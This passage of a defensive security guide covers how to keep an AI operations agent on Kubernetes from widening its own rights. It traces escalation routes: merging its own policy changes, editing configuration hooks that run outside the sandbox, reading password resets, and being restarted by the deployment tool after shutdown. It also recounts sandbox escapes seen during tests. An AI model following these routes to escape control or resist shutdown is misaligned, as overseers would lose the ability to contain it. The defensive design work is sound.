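An attacker who can edit the API server's roles and admission policies doesn't have to get around them. Every trusted component has this weakness. Whoever can change its code, settings or credentials controls what it does, and so belongs to the trusted computing base too. The operations agent's system has at least eight kinds of administrative path:

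| Administrative path | What someone who controls it could do |
|---|---|
| Policy files | Remove the limit of one restart in ten minutes |
| Tool registry (the list of approved adapters) | Add an adapter that an attacker runs |
| Image registry | Replace the tool controller's software |
| Deployment pipeline | Install a different controller, policy or role |
| Role and cloud-identity bindings | Make the Kubernetes adapter a cluster administrator |
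| Update channels | Deliver altered software under a trusted name |
| Administrator consoles | Change any of the above by hand |
| Recovery accounts | Reset an administrator's password and log in as that person |

Few companies would give an agent direct access to any of these, but the agent may be able to change something that can in turn change one of them. Such chains are easy to miss when each team checks only its own part of the system.

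### Searching for a path

An engineer can look for these chains with a graph:

1. List every component, account, repository and person in the system, including the administrative paths.
2. Draw an arrow from A to B if A can modify B, deploy B or issue credentials for B.
3. Start a second list, of everything an attacker controls, with only the agent on it.
4. Add whatever the arrows from that list lead to, and repeat until nothing new appears.
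5. If the list now includes a trusted component, remove at least one arrow from every path that leads there.

Some changes need two parties, such as an author and a reviewer. The arrow for such a change has two starting points, and the engineer follows it only when both are on the attacker's list. The list never gets shorter, so the search ends after at most as many rounds as there are items in the system. A short script can run the search in a moment.

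Drawing the arrows takes longer because they must show everything each account can do, which may be far more than it normally does. For example, the Git adapter might offer the agent no merge tool but hold a token that allows merging. A search from the agent alone finds no problem. If the engineer adds the adapter to the attacker's list and searches again, the results show that a flaw in the adapter would expose everything the token can change.

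### Merging a change and proposing one

Suppose the company keeps its cluster configuration in a deployment repository, which contains the payment service's settings along with the tool controller's policy, the adapters' roles and the network rules. A deployment tool such as Argo CD or Flux watches the main branch, which is the approved version, and applies every change to the cluster.

If the agent may merge changes to the main branch, the graph contains this path:

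Operations agent → main branch → deployment tool → tool controller's policy

The agent could merge a policy change that permits it to restart the database. Once the deployment tool had applied the new policy, the tool controller would allow the restart, and every component would have worked as designed. Text in a customer's order form could even have prompted the agent to make the change.

If the agent may only open a pull request, the arrow to the main branch needs both the agent and an engineer. The search starts with the agent alone, so it stops at the proposal and never reaches the policy. This result depends on an independent review, which the company should check with four questions:

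- Can the agent approve its own proposal, or get another agent to approve it?
- Can the Git adapter's account change the list of reviewers or switch off the review?
- Does the pipeline run code from the proposal before anyone has read it? Many pipelines test proposals automatically. If those tests have production credentials, opening a pull request is enough to use them.
- Does an approval survive a later change? The Git server should cancel it whenever the proposal changes.

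The agent can also change the policy if an engineer approves its proposals without reading them. Podala Narasimha lists subtly harmful pull requests as a remaining risk in his design, and says that only the quality of the review can control them. The company can make good review easier by moving the trusted components' configuration to a separate repository where the agent can't propose changes. Engineers reviewing the agent's proposals then only have to consider the payment service.

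### What the theory of permissions can guarantee

Computer scientists asked in the 1970s whether a general method could find every such path. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. To change the table, a command first checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a fixed series of steps, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy rows or columns. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another program the right to read it.

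The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could give a right to someone who doesn't already have it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this for every possible set of commands. Because commands can keep creating rows and columns, the table can imitate the memory of any computer. An algorithm that could always answer the safety question could therefore determine whether any program ever stops, which is impossible.

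The proof rules out a universal checker, but people may still be able to check a particular cluster. Harrison and colleagues compare this to programming languages, where no method can detect ambiguity in every grammar, yet people can prove that a particular language's grammar is unambiguous. They also give an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they consider such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li later found an error in a proof about this restricted case, which they describe in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. If a system can't create new accounts or objects, its table has a finite number of possible states, so a computer could in principle check them all.

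Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, got a more useful answer by studying one fixed set of rules, the take-grant model. The model is a graph whose arrows show which rights each party has over others. If A has the "take" right over B, A can acquire any right that B has. If A has the "grant" right over B, A can give B any right that A has. Parties can also create new objects and give up rights. Their algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

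*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) restates the result for systems in which everything in the graph can act. A party can obtain a right if and only if somebody already has it and an unbroken chain of take or grant arrows connects the two. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter.

Suppose the deployment tool has "take" over the agent and also has the right to edit the policy. The only take or grant arrow points from the tool to the agent, but the right can still travel the other way:

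1. The agent creates a folder, with "take" and "grant" over it.
2. The deployment tool takes "grant" over the folder from the agent.
3. The tool grants the folder its own right to edit the policy.
4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

A real deployment tool would do much the same if it wrote its own token to a log that the agent can read. The modification graph would show this only if the engineer had drawn an arrow for the logged token. The graph's arrows work roughly like "take". It also assumes that only parties on the attacker's list misbehave, whereas Snyder's result assumes that everyone cooperates.

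Snyder also calculates the "conspiracy", the smallest number of parties that must act for a right to spread. In the folder example, the agent and the deployment tool must both act, so the number is two. A company could compare designs the same way. A policy is less secure if an attacker can change it by controlling the agent and misleading one program than if two engineers must also make a mistake.

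The take-grant algorithm gives an exact answer under its own rules, but Kubernetes has different ones. The model has no direct equivalent of an expiring token, an admission policy or a change that needs two people's consent. It can still help find real flaws. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* extended the model, used it to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system, and worked out how to fix them. For the operations agent, a search that finds no path is good evidence only if the engineer has included every arrow in the graph.

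### The deployment system's identity

Deployment systems need broad rights because they install everything else, so their accounts deserve particular attention in the graph. *Understanding Current Threats to Kubernetes Environments*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how attackers gained control of one of these accounts. Unit 42 links the human attackers to a North Korean state-sponsored group, and its account doesn't involve an AI agent.

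In mid-2025, attackers took over a developer's computer at a cryptocurrency exchange. The developer had an open, privileged cloud session, which the attackers used to run a pod in the production cluster. They got the token of the deployment system's service account from there, which let them read secrets and change workloads in many namespaces. They then moved on to the exchange's cloud systems and stole millions in cryptocurrency.

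At least two separations were missing, because the developer's everyday session could deploy to production and one deployment account had rights across the cluster. An agent with permission to create pods could start with almost the same access as that session. *Kubernetes attack surface explodes* (van Klinken, 2026) summarises Unit 42's advice as narrow roles, tokens that expire with their pods, and continuous monitoring of running workloads.

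Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a very similar theft in 2025, also carried out through a powerful deployment account. Neither report names the victim, so they may describe the same incident and shouldn't count as independent cases.

Google's report describes a separate case in which attackers stole a developer's GitHub access token and used it to get into the company's deployment pipeline. The pipeline had a role in Amazon's cloud that could create other roles, so the attackers used it to create an administrator role. They gained full control of the cloud account less than 72 hours after stealing the token, then copied data and destroyed production systems.

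The pipeline's cloud credentials were temporary, but the attackers could request new ones as long as they controlled the pipeline. Google recommends that a pipeline that only updates existing infrastructure should not have permission to create new roles. If someone needs that permission, it should require a second person's approval or last only for a limited time.

The payment company could split its deployment tool in the same way. One account would update only the payment service. Another would update roles, policies and the tool controller, but only after a platform engineer had approved the change. The agent's proposals would go only to the first account.

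Outside suppliers also have deployment accounts. In March 2026, according to Unit 42, attackers used a service account at Aqua Security to alter trivy-action, which runs the company's security scanner in other companies' pipelines. Aqua had not completely replaced its credentials after a smaller breach in February. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags to malicious code. Because a tag's owner can point it to different code, a pipeline could request the same version as the day before and receive different software. A pipeline that identified the code by its hash would have kept the old version, but somebody must then update the hash to get security fixes.

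### Configuration files and digests

Some of the files that need protection are in the agent's own working folder. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* covers coding agents, whose folders often contain configuration files with commands that run automatically, such as hooks or the command that starts a local adapter. These commands often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit the files can run code without the sandbox's restrictions. Instruction files are also risky because an injected sentence can affect every later session. If a changed file gets into a shared repository, it can affect everyone who copies it.

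NVIDIA says an agent must never change configuration files, wherever they are, and the product shouldn't offer the user a button to approve the change. The user has to edit the file directly, but can approve most other risky actions one at a time. For especially sensitive files outside the working folder, NVIDIA recommends a company-wide list of forbidden changes that neither a user's settings nor an approval can override. It based these rules on its security testers' experience.

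For the operations agent, the simplest protection is to keep the policy file in the tool controller's pod, where the agent cannot access it. If the agent needs to read its instructions from a file, Kubernetes can mount that file read-only. This protects the copy in the pod, but the agent must also be unable to edit the original in the cluster or the deployment repository.

The company also needs to know if someone changes a protected file anyway. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing computes hashes of the policy gate's code and its policy file when a version is final, and stores them where the agent can't write. If the hashes were stored next to the files, an attacker who changed the policy could update its hash too.

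An accident during Jing's tests shows why detection is useful. With the sandbox switched off, two of the test attacks reached the live installation through an administrative network share and deleted a protected file. A check that ran after each test detected the change, and Jing restored an exact copy. A digest can't prevent such damage, but a tool controller that compares its policy with the stored digest at start-up can refuse to run if the policy has been altered.

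When an authorised person changes a policy, image or adapter, the old approval shouldn't carry over to the new version. Pinning tool descriptions applies this rule, while the Docker vulnerability CVE-2026-136998 broke it by letting a changed destination inherit an earlier approval. Someone other than the author of the change should approve the new digest.

### Who may change role and cloud bindings

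A service account with few rights can gain many more from one new role binding. Agent Sandbox's *Protecting Agentic Sandboxes with OPA Gatekeeper* offers a rule against this for sandboxes. Gatekeeper is an add-on that checks changes before the API server accepts them. Under this rule, it rejects any attempt to create or edit a role binding for a service account that a Sandbox object's pod is using, even if an administrator makes the request by mistake.

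The rule has several gaps:

- It allows a binding for an account that no sandbox is using yet, so somebody could add the rights first and start the sandbox afterwards.
- It doesn't protect accounts that only ordinary pods use, such as those of the adapters.
- It relies on Gatekeeper's stored copy of the pod list, which may not yet include a pod that has just started.
- It checks bindings but not roles. If the account already has a role, someone can add permissions to that role without changing the binding.
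- It looks for individual service accounts, so it would probably miss a binding that gives rights to all the accounts in a namespace as a group.

A broader rule would be better for the operations agent's system. An admission policy could reject every change to roles and bindings in the payments and tools namespaces unless it comes from the platform team's deployment account. The trusted computing base would then include that account and anyone who can edit the admission policy. Some people and accounts must be trusted under any arrangement, but the company can keep their number small.

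Cloud rights need similar care because each provider stores the link between a service account and a cloud role in a different place. Amazon customers declare it in an association or in the role's trust policy, Microsoft customers in a credential in the Entra identity service, and Google customers in an access policy. Podala Narasimha points out that this location determines which team controls the link. He wants the platform team to always own it and manage it through reviewed configuration files.

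An agent that can edit its own namespace might widen its cloud rights by changing an annotation, a note attached to its service account that can name the cloud role to use. The cloud provider also checks whether the role accepts that account, but this is little help if the role accepts any service account in the namespace, so each role should accept exactly one.

### Administrators and recovery accounts

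The same engineer may talk to the agent, approve restarts and maintain the agent's policy, but should use a separate administrator account to maintain the policy. An attacker who takes over the engineer's everyday session, as happened to the developer at the exchange, then can't use it to change the policy. The administrator account should require phishing-resistant login, and the engineer should use it only for administration.

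The consoles of the tool controller, the deployment tool and the identity provider should be on a network that the agent, its sandbox and ordinary office computers can't reach. Code running in the sandbox can then do much less with a stolen administrator password. Google recommends requiring a second person's approval for the most destructive actions, such as clearing logs or deleting backups, because attackers increasingly destroy logs to hide their work and backups to prevent recovery.

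Recovery accounts are easy to leave out of the graph because people seldom use them. Suppose the operations agent can read the on-call team's mailbox to find alerts, and the Git server sends password resets to the same address. The agent can then request a reset, log in as an engineer and merge its own proposal. Sending resets to a mailbox the agent cannot read removes this path from the graph. The company should keep the credentials for its emergency administrator account offline, receive an alert whenever somebody uses the account, and replace the credentials after each use.

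### Stopping the agent without its help

A hijacked agent may ignore an instruction to stop, so the company has to be able to stop it from outside. Podala Narasimha argues that revoking its identity is enough even if its pod keeps running, because every route out of the pod checks that identity. In practice, the components stop accepting the identity at different times:

| Step | What it stops | What may continue |
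|---|---|---|
| The tool controller rejects the agent's identity and cancels its held requests | New calls, and approvals that arrive late | Operations that an adapter has already started |
| An engineer deletes the agent's pod and sandbox | The agent loop and its scripts | Use of a copied token at any service that checks only its signature, until the token expires |
| An engineer removes the link to the cloud role | New cloud credentials | Credentials that the provider has already issued |
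| An engineer blocks the pods' network access | Connections from any pod that is still running | Use of a stolen credential from another computer |

The tool controller should act first, because it can stop new calls immediately. If the attacker may also have taken over an adapter, the engineer has to revoke the adapter's account as well.

The deployment tool can undo a shutdown. If the repository specifies one copy of the agent and an engineer manually reduces the number to zero, the tool may detect the difference and start the agent again. Google warns about automatic controls that reverse containment in this way. The shutdown procedure should therefore pause the deployment tool for that agent or also set the number to zero in the repository. The agent must have no path to the shutdown controls, so the graph search should treat them as trusted components.

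Google also advises giving responders the access they need before an incident. It recommends requiring a person's approval before an automatic system isolates anything in production, because shutting down a production system can do as much damage as an attack. The operations agent is an exception because payments continue without it. The company can let an alarm stop the agent automatically, as long as an engineer can still restart the payment service by hand and the team has practised doing so.

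### When agents maintain their own infrastructure

These protections are inconvenient for teams that want an agent to maintain its own adapters, network rules and instructions. If the log adapter breaks overnight, an agent that may only propose changes can write the repair but must wait for someone to approve it. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that approvals slow repairs and suggests giving agents more freedom as evidence accumulates.

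A rough calculation suggests that review time depends mostly on how many changes need review. If the agent proposes 20 changes a week and each takes ten minutes to read, review takes more than three hours a week. If only two of the 20 affect trusted components and fixed rules can safely merge the rest, review takes 20 minutes. One such rule could accept any change that only sets the number of copies of the payment service to between two and ten. The agent must not be able to edit the merge rules.

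If the operations agent and the website agent can change each other's policies, either one can still widen its own rights through the other. A separate maintenance agent whose policy neither can change is safer, but it becomes part of the trusted computing base. It would at least have to avoid reading customers' text, and people would have to maintain its policy.

A disposable test cluster is probably the best compromise. The agent can change anything there, including its own policy and adapters, as long as the cluster has no production credentials and no production system accepts the cluster's identities. When a repair works, the agent proposes it for production along with the test results. An engineer still has to read the proposal, and should get the results directly from the test system rather than from the agent's summary.
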